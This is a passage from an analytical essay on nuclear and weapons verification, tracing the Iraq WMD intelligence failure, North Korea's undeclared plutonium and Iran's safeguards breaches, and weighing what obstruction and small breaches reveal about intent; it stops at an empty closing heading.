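The commission told Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgements, according to the Arms Control Association. The exception was missiles. In February 2003 the UN ruled Iraq's Al Samud II missiles illegal, and Iraq was still destroying them when the inspectors left the next month. The Survey Group also learned that the Iraqi intelligence service had run undeclared laboratories to test poisons, partly on human subjects, but it found no sign that the laboratories were making chemical weapons for the army.

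The Survey Group concluded that Saddam still wanted to rebuild banned weapons once sanctions ended, especially missiles and battlefield chemical weapons, mainly because he feared Iran. He had no written plan and no staff of planners. The evidence came largely from detained officials, who said they had inferred his wishes from long association with him, and the Survey Group acknowledged that many detainees feared prosecution and slanted their answers. If it was right, Saddam was hedging, and the CIA had read his motives partly correctly in 1991. But the agencies had described active programmes, which went much further than a wish to rebuild weapons some day.

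### How the inference went wrong

The estimate that Iraq had 500 tonnes of chemical weapons is a clear example of inferring a large breach from a small one. According to the Silberman-Robb Commission, analysts had little direct evidence of a stockpile and relied mostly on gaps in Iraq's accounts and on what its factories could have produced. Iraq had created many of those gaps by destroying weapons without witnesses or records.

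The commission thought it was reasonable to start from the hypothesis that Iraq still had weapons. It criticised analysts for letting that hypothesis become a presumption, so that they required proof that Iraq did not have weapons and explained away evidence that did not fit. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most of the agencies thought they were for uranium centrifuges. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The Survey Group later concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

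Other evidence was less independent than it looked. A chemical weapons specialist told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think that Iraq had little left. They changed their minds after an informant codenamed Curveball invented a story about mobile biological laboratories, because they thought a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Analysts also thought that satellite pictures showed growing activity at suspected chemical sites in 2002, but the apparent growth came from photographing those sites more often.

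The commission found that in twelve years the intelligence agencies had written no paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons to escape sanctions. A 2006 internal CIA review, obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), similarly faulted analysts for failing to examine Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism".

### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer describes a dilemma for a state that has cheated and now wants relief from punishment. Iraq could not get sanctions lifted while it denied its past programmes. Admitting more did not work either, because each new admission proved that its earlier declarations were false and gave other governments a reason to ask what else was missing. Destroying the weapons did not solve the problem, because Iraq had still lied about them.

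Iraqi officials feared that exposure would bring more than sanctions. Iraq had tested chemical and biological weapons on political prisoners, and its officials talked among themselves about the Nuremberg trials. The security services had helped to run the biological programme and had carried out much of the secret destruction in 1991. Officials would not implicate those services, so they could not give a convincing account of the programme or the destruction.

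Iraq also had ordinary security reasons to restrict inspectors' access to Saddam's residences and his bodyguards' offices. Iraqi officials suspected some inspectors were spies. They were at least partly right, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspection effort to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services.

The regime also had less control over its own people than outsiders assumed. Ministers spent hours pleading with staff to cooperate and assuring them that the order was genuine. Some scientists still hid documents and centrifuge designs, in a few cases in their gardens, because they hoped to sell them or expected the regime to fall. Saddam asked his officials whether Iraq had any active programmes. Braut-Hegghammer thinks he was checking on scientists he could not supervise, though she grants that he may also have been interested in restarting work.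 When scientists proposed new weapons projects after 1998, their superiors refused because the projects would violate UN resolutions.

In the last months before the war, Iraq's fear of looking guilty made it look more suspicious. In 2002 officials considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. They decided against it, partly to protect former suppliers and partly because they thought releasing the details would break non-proliferation rules. None of them objected that publication would expose a current programme. When the UN demanded a new declaration that autumn, they deleted some information Iraq had given before, in case somebody read it as a violation.

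They also told soldiers never to mention nerve gas. As evidence of concealment, Colin Powell, by then Secretary of State, played the Security Council an intercepted order to remove the words "nerve agents". Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* describes a later Pentagon study, which concluded that Powell and the intelligence agencies had misread the order. When the nuclear inspectors asked about the tubes and other American claims early in 2003, Iraqi officials investigated each one, but the inspectors' agency took weeks to report their answers.

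A rival explanation holds that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had weapons. The Survey Group found some support for it, and a few UN inspectors had suggested it as early as 1992. But it is hard to reconcile with Iraq's repeated public statements that it had no weapons, and it cannot explain why officials gave such different reasons in private. In *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025), Reid Pauly puts more of the blame on Washington, arguing that the main obstacle to openness was that the United States could not convince Iraq that sanctions would ever end. This fits Braut-Hegghammer's account well, since Iraq could have escaped its dilemma much more easily if honesty had been reliably rewarded.

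### What obstruction was worth as evidence

Few law-abiding states turn inspectors away, so a refusal can be strong evidence when the question is whether a state is cheating or complying. After 1991, Iraq was already known to have cheated, and analysts needed to know whether it had kept its weapons or destroyed them. A former cheater has reasons to obstruct inspectors in either case, so obstruction was weaker evidence that Iraq still had weapons.

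As an invented example, suppose 90 per cent of former cheaters that kept their weapons would obstruct inspectors, and so would 60 per cent of those that destroyed them. Obstruction would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and an analyst who began at even odds should raise the chance of hidden weapons to 60 per cent after seeing it. With a ratio of 19, as in the earlier illustration of access refusal, the same analyst would reach 95 per cent. Nobody can work out the real ratio from one country, but the Iraqi records give good reason to think it was low by 2002.

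It had probably been higher in the early 1990s. In 1991 Iraq obstructed inspectors because it had nuclear equipment to hide, and until 1995 it was protecting a working biological plant. Observers in those years were right to infer from its evasions that it was hiding something important. The evasions continued after most of the weapons and plants were gone, but observers kept giving them the same weight.

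Searches that found nothing deserved more weight over time. Before 1991, inspectors learned little from finding nothing, because Iraq chose what they saw. After 1996, UN inspectors found no conclusive evidence against Iraq's claim to have disarmed. When they returned in November 2002, they could go almost anywhere, and they carried out more than 700 inspections before the war without finding a stockpile. If such a search had an even chance of missing hidden stocks, finding nothing would cut the 60 per cent estimate to about 43 per cent. But American analysts remembered how thoroughly Iraq had fooled them before 1991, and took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding its weapons.

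### Was the suspicion reasonable?

The commission thought so, up to a point. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had lied about nearly every programme and had ended cooperation with inspectors in 1998. Other countries' intelligence services and most of the inspectors also believed he had kept some weapons. So did many of his own generals, who were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that he had none. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because nearly all of them based their belief on the same behaviour.

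The political scientist Robert Jervis defended the analysts more strongly in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He argued that the official inquiries were too quick to assume that a wrong answer must come from bad methods. In his view, better methods would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have reversed their conclusion, because hidden weapons were the most plausible explanation for Saddam's behaviour. Jervis did blame the analysts for not recognising how much they relied on that plausibility, and for paying too little attention to the absence of evidence they should have found if they were right.

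Jervis is persuasive that the suspicion was reasonable. In 2002 a careful analyst who knew Iraq's history could well have thought it more likely than not that some chemical or biological weapons remained. But Iraq's obstruction could not justify the high confidence the agencies claimed that it had such weapons. The agencies also didn't reopen their estimate when the inspectors' searches began to turn up nothing.

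The Carnegie Endowment (2005) also questioned whether Iraq's conduct or poor analysis could explain the error, because the same agencies, using the same methods, had written more cautious and more accurate estimates from 1998 to 2001. Iraq had been shutting inspectors out since 1998, so its obstruction does not explain why the estimates became so much more confident in 2002. The commission found no evidence of political pressure, but Carnegie pointed to a passage in the commission's report where an intelligence officer said that the Energy Department's position on the nuclear programme had "made sense politically but not substantively". Pollack thinks that the agencies overestimated Iraq's programmes and that the Bush administration then stretched their estimates to argue for immediate war.

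## North Korea: from a plutonium discrepancy to a nuclear test

Iraq had been able to hide its early nuclear work because IAEA inspectors saw only the sites it declared. By 1992 the agency had better laboratory methods and satellite pictures from governments. Using both in North Korea, it had reason to think within about two months of the first inspection that the government had understated its plutonium. Fourteen years later North Korea tested a nuclear bomb. North Korea is the strongest case for treating a small breach as a warning, although the discrepancy was evidence of a programme already under way. The country had started building its plutonium reactor more than a decade before inspectors found the discrepancy.

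### A safeguards agreement nearly five years late

North Korea joined the IAEA in 1974. In 1977 it accepted safeguards on a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a related test facility. The agreement was of an older type that covered only named facilities. In 1979 North Korea began building a larger reactor of its own at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) explains that Britain and France developed this type of reactor in the 1950s to make plutonium for weapons as well as electricity. It runs on natural uranium, so North Korea could fuel it without an enrichment plant. The reactor started up in 1986 and could make enough plutonium for roughly one bomb a year.

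North Korea broke no rule by starting this work in secret. It had not yet joined the NPT and had no duty to declare the new plants, as the Nautilus Institute's *Policy Forum 10-055* notes. It joined on 12 December 1985. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, cites reports that the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for supplying power reactors, which it never delivered. The treaty gave North Korea 18 months to bring a comprehensive safeguards agreement into force, but it did not do so until 10 April 1992.

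According to the History News Network's *The History of the 1994 Agreed Framework* (2006), nobody objected at first when the agency extended North Korea's deadline. Dozens of other NPT members had also missed theirs, though most of them had no nuclear plants to inspect. North Korea's delay began to look deliberate when it set political conditions. According to a fact sheet from SSPC, an Indian research group, North Korea demanded in February 1990 that the United States remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea and end the annual "Team Spirit" military exercise there. It also wanted the right to cancel the agreement if it disliked how the nuclear powers behaved. The United States withdrew the weapons in 1991 and called off the 1992 exercise, and North Korea signed the agreement on 30 January 1992.

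During the delay, North Korea built and began operating a plant for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Lateness alone was weak evidence, but it was more troubling in a country with a plutonium reactor that no inspector had visited.

### What the samples showed

North Korea's initial declaration, of 4 May 1992, was surprisingly full. It listed the Yongbyon reactor, two much larger ones under construction and the nearly finished reprocessing plant, which North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. North Korean officials also invited the agency to visit any site in the country, declared or not. They said the reprocessing plant had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods. Albright puts the declared amount at about 90 grams, recovered from roughly 70 rods.

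The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and swabbed the insides of the sealed glove boxes where technicians had handled freshly purified plutonium. The agency's laboratories found three inconsistencies.

The dates were wrong. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was separated:

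americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

where t is the number of years since separation. The ratio is about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the glove-box samples should have given the same date. Instead they pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The declared plutonium and waste also did not match. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of its plutonium that is plutonium-240, and reprocessing does not change this share. Plutonium and waste from the same fuel should therefore contain the same mixture of plutonium isotopes, but these did not. In his briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix compared them to "two gloves which don't match". There had to be more plutonium and more waste than North Korea had declared.

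Finally, the agency calculated that the fuel had spent more time under irradiation than North Korea claimed, and would therefore have contained more plutonium.

North Korea answered that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the agency had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. It produced few operating records to support this. According to Albright, some American and agency officials thought these answers could explain a few of the findings, but not the glove-box measurements.

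Blix told the Security Council that errors in a first declaration were common and that the agency normally cleared them up. It had resolved some minor ones with North Korea. The discrepancy became suspicious because months of questions, further sampling and meetings did not resolve it.

### Grams or kilograms

The samples showed that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared, but not how much more, because a trace of plutonium shows a batch's composition but not its size. Inspectors considered two explanations. North Korea might have reprocessed extra fuel from the small research reactor, which would have added a few tens of grams at most, or it might have secretly unloaded fuel from the Yongbyon reactor, which could have yielded several kilograms.

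American intelligence knew that the reactor had shut down for some 70 to 100 days in 1989. Albright used this to estimate the upper range:

1. The shutdown was long enough to remove between half and all of the fuel, or 25 to 50 tonnes.
2. The isotopes in the agency's samples implied that each tonne contained about 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium.
3. The removed fuel would therefore have held about 7 to 14 kilograms. Some plutonium is always lost in processing, and Albright estimated that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms.

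That was enough for one or perhaps two bombs. The CIA reached a similar estimate, but Albright warned that such figures might be too high, because no analyst wanted to be the one who underestimated the danger.

The gap mattered because it was the difference between a minor breach and a major defection. A hundred grams is about an eightieth of the 8 kilograms that the agency defines as a significant quantity. A few dozen undeclared grams would have had no military value, but undeclared kilograms would probably have meant that North Korea had already broken its central promise under the NPT.

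### The refused inspection

Nuclear waste could show whether North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. In late 1992 the agency received American satellite pictures of two suspected waste sites at Yongbyon. One had the same layout as a waste site at Tuwaitha in Iraq, but North Korea had since covered it with earth and planted trees and shrubs on top. The other was a building near the reprocessing plant. Agency officials who visited it that September saw a one-storey military store, but earlier pictures showed a lower storey, which the North Koreans had since buried.

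North Korea withdrew its open invitation and refused access to both sites, saying they were military and unconnected with nuclear work. It also objected that the agency was relying on another country's intelligence. On 9 February 1993 Blix made the agency's first formal request for a special inspection of undeclared sites. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that the Board called access "essential and urgent" on 25 February, that North Korea gave the three months' notice the NPT requires for withdrawal on 12 March, and that the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council on 1 April.

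North Korea's refusal to admit inspectors was strong evidence that it was hiding nuclear waste. A state can have honest reasons to keep foreigners out of military buildings, and the US-South Korean exercise Team Spirit had resumed that March, but the agency had offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets. Military secrecy also doesn't explain why North Korea would bury half of a building next to a reprocessing plant, and an American official told Albright that the North Koreans had camouflaged the sites shortly before inspections began. The refusal was weaker evidence of how much plutonium they had, since even a small undeclared amount would have shown their declaration to be false. Fischer adds that the United States later had to bargain with North Korea over its nuclear plants, so uncertainty about its plutonium stock may have helped North Korea.

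The Security Council did little in response. In May it invited North Korea to meet its obligations, with China and Pakistan abstaining. On 11 June the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal, one day before it was due to take effect. North Korea then claimed a special status, neither fully inside the treaty nor outside it, and allowed only limited inspections.

### The reactor's lost history

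The agency had one more way to learn what had happened in 1989. If the reactor still held its original fuel, the rods would show about eight years of irradiation. If North Korea had replaced the fuel in 1989, the rods would show only about five. Irradiation in the middle of the core was several times higher than at the edge, so inspectors needed to know where each rod had been. They asked to select a few hundred of the roughly 7,700 rods as the operators took them out.

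In May 1994 North Korea began unloading without these arrangements. It had said the work would take two months but finished most of it in less than one, working around the clock with an unloading machine that Western intelligence had not known about. It offered to let inspectors sample the rods later, in the storage pond, where nobody could tell which part of the core they came from. On 2 June Blix reported that the agency could no longer make the measurements it needed.

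When the reactor was due for refuelling, North Korea let inspectors watch the spent fuel, which held an estimated 25 kilograms of plutonium, plus or minus 8, but made sure they could not reconstruct its past activities. The difference between verifying what North Korea currently had and what it had done before became important in the negotiations that followed.

The Board suspended about $250,000 a year of technical aid, and North Korea left the agency, though not the NPT. China and Japan opposed stronger sanctions, and North Korea said that sanctions would mean war. The danger of war eased only after former president Jimmy Carter met the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, in Pyongyang. The agency had detected the violation quickly, but other governments had not agreed on what to do after detection, which was Iklé's question.

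### The Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea froze its reactors and reprocessing plant under the agency's monitoring and promised eventually to dismantle them. In return, the United States would organise the supply of two modern power reactors by a target date of 2003 and deliver heavy fuel oil in the meantime. Both sides would ease trade restrictions and move towards diplomatic relations. North Korea did not have to account fully for its past plutonium until a significant part of the new reactor project was complete, just before the key nuclear components were due to arrive. Fischer writes that the United States had decided it could accept uncertainty about the hidden plutonium, but not the production of more.

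The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years, and the IAEA kept inspectors there throughout, but it learned no more about North Korea's past nuclear activities. The agency's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) counts 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the main questions. In September 2000 the agency estimated that it would need three to four years to verify the initial declaration. It had to finish before the key reactor components were delivered, which was due in mid-2005, so the work had to begin by about mid-2002. North Korea would not discuss it. The reactor project was also late, and workers poured the first concrete only in August 2002.

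In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, confronted North Korean officials with intelligence about a secret programme to enrich uranium. The United States said the officials had admitted it, though North Korea later disputed this. The organisation in charge of the reactor project stopped the oil deliveries from December. North Korea lifted the freeze on 13 December, began cutting the agency's seals on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT.

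That year it restarted the reactor and reprocessed the fuel it had unloaded in 1994. On 9 October 2006 it carried out its first nuclear test, with a yield that *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* puts at under 1 kiloton. It allowed inspectors back in 2007 to monitor a shutdown at Yongbyon and expelled them again in April 2009. It had carried out six tests by September 2017.

*North Korea Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin, 2021) estimates that North Korea had enough material for about 45 bombs by the end of 2020, including 25 to 48 kilograms of plutonium and very roughly 650 to 900 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. NK News cites a higher South Korean estimate of 70 kilograms of plutonium. The most recent calculation, in *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis* (Jung, Bosse and Göttsche, 2025), puts the Yongbyon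 reactor's total output up to 2018 at about 81 kilograms, some of which North Korea has since used in tests or lost in processing. If Hecker and Serbin's estimates are even roughly right, most of the arsenal's potential now comes from uranium rather than the plutonium that started the dispute.

Nobody outside North Korea yet knows whether it unloaded the reactor in 1989. Jung and colleagues show in simulations that future inspectors might find out by analysing the mixed waste, because five batches of fuel would leave a different pattern of isotopes from six. The simulated plutonium totals with and without a 1989 unloading differ by only about 4 kilograms.

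### What came first

| Period | Treaty obligations | Nuclear work |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–79 | Older safeguards agreement covers the research reactor from 1977 | Scientists separate grams of plutonium; construction of the Yongbyon reactor begins |
| 1985–91 | North Korea joins the NPT; its safeguards agreement is overdue from June 1987 | The reactor starts; North Korea builds the reprocessing plant and separates plutonium |
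| 1992–94 | Inspectors find the discrepancy; North Korea refuses the special inspection and unloads the reactor | The reactor keeps running until April 1994 |
| 1994–2002 | The freeze holds, but the past remains unverified | Plutonium production stops; the United States alleges secret enrichment |
| 2003–06 | North Korea leaves the NPT | It reprocesses the 1994 fuel and tests a bomb |

Inspectors found the discrepancy long before the nuclear test, but North Korea had already separated the undeclared plutonium between 1989 and 1991. If it separated kilograms for use in weapons, the major defection had happened before inspectors arrived, and they discovered part of it. If it separated only grams, it was at least practising how to make the material for a bomb and lying about it. Either way, North Korea did not begin with a harmless lapse and progress to a serious one.

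North Korea's safeguards agreement was already overdue when it separated the plutonium, so the delay is a better candidate for an early warning. But the delay began after North Korea had built the reactor. UNIDIR notes that North Korea also violated some of its obligations under the older safeguards agreement in the 1970s and 1980s, but that these breaches came to light only during the investigation of 1993. They might have been valuable warnings if discovered at the time, but by 1993 the agency already had stronger evidence.

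The hidden plutonium may not have contributed to the bomb. The fuel that North Korea reprocessed in 2003 contained much more plutonium than the highest estimates of what it had concealed. Inspectors had been watching that fuel for eight years, and North Korea took it openly by expelling them.

### Was the outcome still open?

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited Yongbyon several times, rejects the idea that the early violations led inevitably to the bomb. In the chapter summaries for his book *Hinge Points* (Stanford University Press), he calls the story of American good faith defeated by North Korean cheating "neither true nor helpful". He thinks North Korea pursued weapons and diplomacy at the same time and that American decisions affected which one prevailed. According to the Arms Control Association's review of the book, he finds at least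 six moments when different choices could have changed the outcome. The first was October 2002, when the Bush administration let the Agreed Framework collapse instead of using it to resolve the enrichment dispute.

Hecker and Serbin estimate that North Korea had no nuclear weapons in 2000 and enough material for four to six by 2008. The Berggruen Institute's *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point* makes a similar case, adding that in October 2002 North Korea had less than a few kilograms of separated plutonium and had frozen production. American officials made bolder claims. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* reports that US intelligence agencies said in the 1990s that North Korea had enough plutonium for one or two weapons, then said in November 2002 that it had the weapons. The CIA returned to the more cautious wording in January 2003, according to the same collection,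 which also reports that the suspected enrichment plant was at least three years from operating. Yet the American response to the plant gave North Korea an excuse to take plutonium it could use within months.

The freeze had also greatly limited North Korea's plutonium production. Albright calculated in 1994 that the existing reactor and the smaller of the two under construction could together make 625 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium by 2010, enough for about 125 bombs. North Korea never finished the second of these reactors, and by 2018 it had made only about an eighth of that amount. The discrepancy did not lead directly to the large plutonium arsenal that an analyst in 1993 might have expected.

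But North Korea's broken promises were more serious than Hecker's critique of Washington might suggest. The United States was late with the reactors and slow to improve relations, whereas North Korea was probably secretly seeking a second source of bomb material. In November 2010 it confirmed its interest in uranium enrichment by showing Hecker a modern centrifuge plant, though that doesn't establish how far the work had progressed by 2002. North Korea also kept its spent fuel and its reprocessing plant throughout the freeze, so it could return to making plutonium whenever it wanted.

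Hecker's account and the plutonium discrepancy are both consistent with a government that was hedging. The evidence available in 1993 made it very likely that North Korea had worked towards a bomb and wanted to keep that option. It could not show whether North Korea would use the option, because its leaders may not have decided, and their decision depended partly on what the United States offered and delivered. Iran has also hidden nuclear work from inspectors but has not tested a weapon. Knowing that North Korea did test one in 2006 can make the 1992 samples seem more predictive than they were. The samples were good evidence of a hidden programme, but nobody could have used them to predict the failure of an agreement that had not yet been negotiated.

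## Iran: repeated safeguards breaches, with the outcome still open

Iran hid nuclear work from inspectors for about 18 years, and American intelligence agencies believe that some of it was meant to produce a weapon. More than two decades after the work was exposed, there is no public evidence that Iran has built one. Some analysts think the breaches were steps in a weapons programme that Iran has never given up. Others think Iran is hedging, by keeping the option of building a weapon without actually building one. Iran's later conduct was slowly providing evidence about which view is right until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants.

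### What came to light in 2002 and 2003

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970, and for three decades inspectors found no serious problems. In 1992, after press reports of secret plants, Iran let inspectors visit every site they chose, and they reported that everything they saw was consistent with peaceful use. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed two undeclared plants, one for uranium enrichment at Natanz and one for heavy water at Arak.

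Building Natanz in secret was not clearly a breach, because Iran's agreement at the time required it to declare a new plant only six months before nuclear material arrived there (Treverton 2013, *CIA Support to Policymakers*). The clear breaches concerned uranium that Iran had already used elsewhere. It had imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds in 1991 but did not acknowledge the import until early 2003, and its officials then denied much of what they had done with the material.

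Iran's denials proved false one by one over the next few months. The table draws on the IAEA director general's report of 10 November 2003, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*.

| Undeclared activity | Dates | How Iran came to admit it |
|---|---|---|
| Converting uranium into the compounds that enrichment requires | 1981–1993 | It denied testing the hardest steps until an analysis of waste in July 2003 contradicted it |
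| Separating a small amount of plutonium | 1988–1992 | It disclosed this in a letter in October 2003 |
| Enriching uranium with lasers | 1991–2003 | It disclosed the programme in the same letter, after dismantling the equipment in May |
| Testing centrifuges with uranium gas | 1999 and 2002 | It blamed leaking valves for 1.9 kilograms of missing gas, then confessed after inspectors found enriched particles at the workshop |

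Most of these breaches were minor, because they gave Iran very little material. The IAEA noted that the quantities were limited but that the work involved enrichment and reprocessing, the most sensitive parts of the fuel cycle. It had no evidence so far that the hidden work was part of a weapons programme, but because Iran had concealed the work, it said it would need time before it could conclude that the programme was peaceful.

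Iran's lie about the missing gas was better evidence of its intentions than the particles at the workshop, although some of the particles were highly enriched uranium and looked like the most serious discovery. Iran said the particles had come in on imported centrifuge parts, and the agency later traced many of the parts to Pakistan and largely accepted this explanation. Iran made up the story about the valves to hide secret enrichment tests.

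### The same breaches, judged three times

The IAEA's Board first judged the breaches on 26 November 2003, in a resolution that "strongly deplores" them and describes a pattern of concealment but does not find Iran in non-compliance. Iran had just agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and to act as if an Additional Protocol were already in force, which it did for about two years.

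On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*. It based the finding on the failures listed in the November 2003 report, although the IAEA resolution records "good progress" in correcting them. The main change since that report was that Iran had restarted uranium conversion in August 2005, which broke a voluntary promise but not its safeguards agreement. Even as it condemned the breaches, the Board described itself as "uncertain of Iran's motives".

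Iran resumed enrichment work in January 2006, and in February the Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association notes that Russia and China voted in favour after abstaining the previous September. The Council told Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it refused.

Dating Iran's breaches by the formal finding would therefore place them two years after Iran admitted them. The timing of the finding depended on diplomacy, and other states with similar lapses got milder treatment.

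### A bomb in stages, or a hedge

American intelligence agencies at first inferred that Iran wanted a bomb. In May 2005 they had high confidence that it was "determined to develop nuclear weapons". In a memorandum from that year, quoted by Treverton, they noted that Iran had run a secret enrichment programme for nearly two decades in violation of its safeguards agreement, and assessed that it was seeking nuclear weapons. A draft estimate in June 2007 reached essentially the same conclusion.

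The agencies then rewrote the draft because of new intelligence. In the published judgments, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007), they had high confidence that Iran halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. Until then, military bodies had been working on a weapon under government direction. The agencies had moderate confidence that the work had not restarted by mid-2007, and moderate-to-high confidence that Iran was at least keeping the option open. They thought Iran stopped mainly because of exposure and foreign pressure, and concluded that it weighed advantages and disadvantages instead of rushing to a weapon regardless of the consequences.

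The halt was narrower than many readers assumed. In a footnote, the agencies defined the weapons programme as weapon design and secret work on conversion and enrichment, and excluded Iran's declared enrichment. Someone who believed Iran was building a bomb in stages could reply that it had stopped the part that was easiest to postpone and continued the slowest part, learning to make the fissile material.

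The estimate caused an uproar in Washington, but Treverton judges, in a study the CIA published, that the estimate's main conclusion "stood the test of time". In January 2012 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was keeping open the option of building nuclear weapons and that he did not know whether it would decide to build them.

In December 2015, the IAEA similarly concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards. It found no credible signs of such work after 2009, and judged that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills.

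Documents that Israel took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 suggest a more ambitious effort. People who have studied them say that Iran originally planned to build five warheads, and that in 2003 officials discussed how to continue some of the research under civilian cover. Iran says the documents are fabricated. If they are genuine, they strengthen the case that Iran had a real weapons programme before 2003, but keeping scientists employed afterwards would be consistent with either planning to build a bomb later or only keeping the option open.

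Ariel Levite, an Israeli specialist in nuclear policy, defined the strategy of nuclear hedging in 2002 as keeping a workable option to acquire nuclear weapons fairly quickly, using the country's own technical capacity. A state that hedges wants the skills, the plants and perhaps the material for a weapon, without the punishment that having one would bring.

The long delay is the best evidence that Iran was hedging. In 2007, US intelligence agencies thought Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015. In March 2025, nearly ten years after that period ended, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that Iran was still not building a nuclear weapon. A government determined to have a bomb would probably have taken more risks to get it.

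The weakness of the hedging explanation is that it is very hard to refute. Each year without a bomb and each technical advance that stops short of one support it. It would have clearly failed only if Iran had begun to build a weapon, and by then a warning would have been of little use.

Bayes' rule can show why the early breaches did not settle the matter. The figures in this example are invented.

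| Explanation | Chance before the breaches | Chance that such a state would hide this work | Chance after the breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely civil programme | 60% | 5% | 8% |
| Hedge | 25% | 80% | 55% |
| Bomb in stages | 15% | 90% | 37% |

The chance of a bomb project more than doubles, almost entirely because the innocent explanation becomes much less likely. The odds of a bomb project against a hedge barely change, from 15:25 to about 17:25, because a state doing either would hide enrichment. The number of breaches adds little evidence, since most of them came from a single policy of concealment.

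### The 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States and five other powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, to hold no more than 300 kilograms of it in the usual gas form, to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, and to accept closer inspection. In return, the other parties lifted many of their sanctions, and the Security Council replaced its earlier resolutions.

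The IAEA reported regularly on the limits and found that Iran kept them until mid-2019, except that its stock of heavy water twice went slightly over the 130-tonne limit in 2016. The stock reached 130.9 tonnes the first time and 130.1 the second, and Iran shipped the surplus abroad. These minor breaches gave no useful warning of what came later.

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then exceeded them in steps:

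- In July 2019 it passed the limits on its stock of uranium and on the level of enrichment.
- In November 2019 it resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant where the deal did not allow it.
- In January 2021 it began enriching to 20 per cent, and in February it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.
- In April 2021 it began enriching to 60 per cent, days after sabotage at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

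Iran announced these steps and took most of them while inspectors were watching. It tied them to the American withdrawal and argued that the deal's text allowed it to stop meeting its obligations if another party stopped first. Iran was still complaining about the withdrawal in February 2026, when its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told a UN disarmament conference that it had "dealt a profound blow to trust", according to The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran.

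Iran gained little material from its concealed breaches before 2003, but hiding them suggested a purpose that it could not admit. The breaches it announced after 2019 gave it far more capability but were weaker evidence of a decision to build a bomb, because a government that wants to trade its programme for sanctions relief has to let the other side see it. However, a government that wants a weapon could also use a genuine grievance as cover. The Jewish Press objects that Iran accumulated far more highly enriched uranium than any plausible civilian need required. This is a strong objection to the claim that the programme was purely civil, but a weaker one to the view that Iran was keeping the option of a bomb open, since a large stock was a bargaining chip and also reduced the time needed to build one.

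The years of compliance are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Under the deal, Iran received sanctions relief for staying within the limits, and either a hedger or a patient bomb-builder might have accepted those terms. Its compliance shows that Iran could restrain itself when rewarded for it, which fits the cost-benefit judgement of 2007. Nobody can know what Iran would have done as the limits began to expire, because the United States withdrew before then.

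While Iran was observing the numerical limits, it was withholding the truth about its earlier nuclear work. In 2019 inspectors found uranium particles at an undeclared warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran, and they later found traces at other undeclared sites. Iran gave no credible explanation. In May 2025 the agency concluded that three of the sites had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

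### From the finding of June 2025 to a second war

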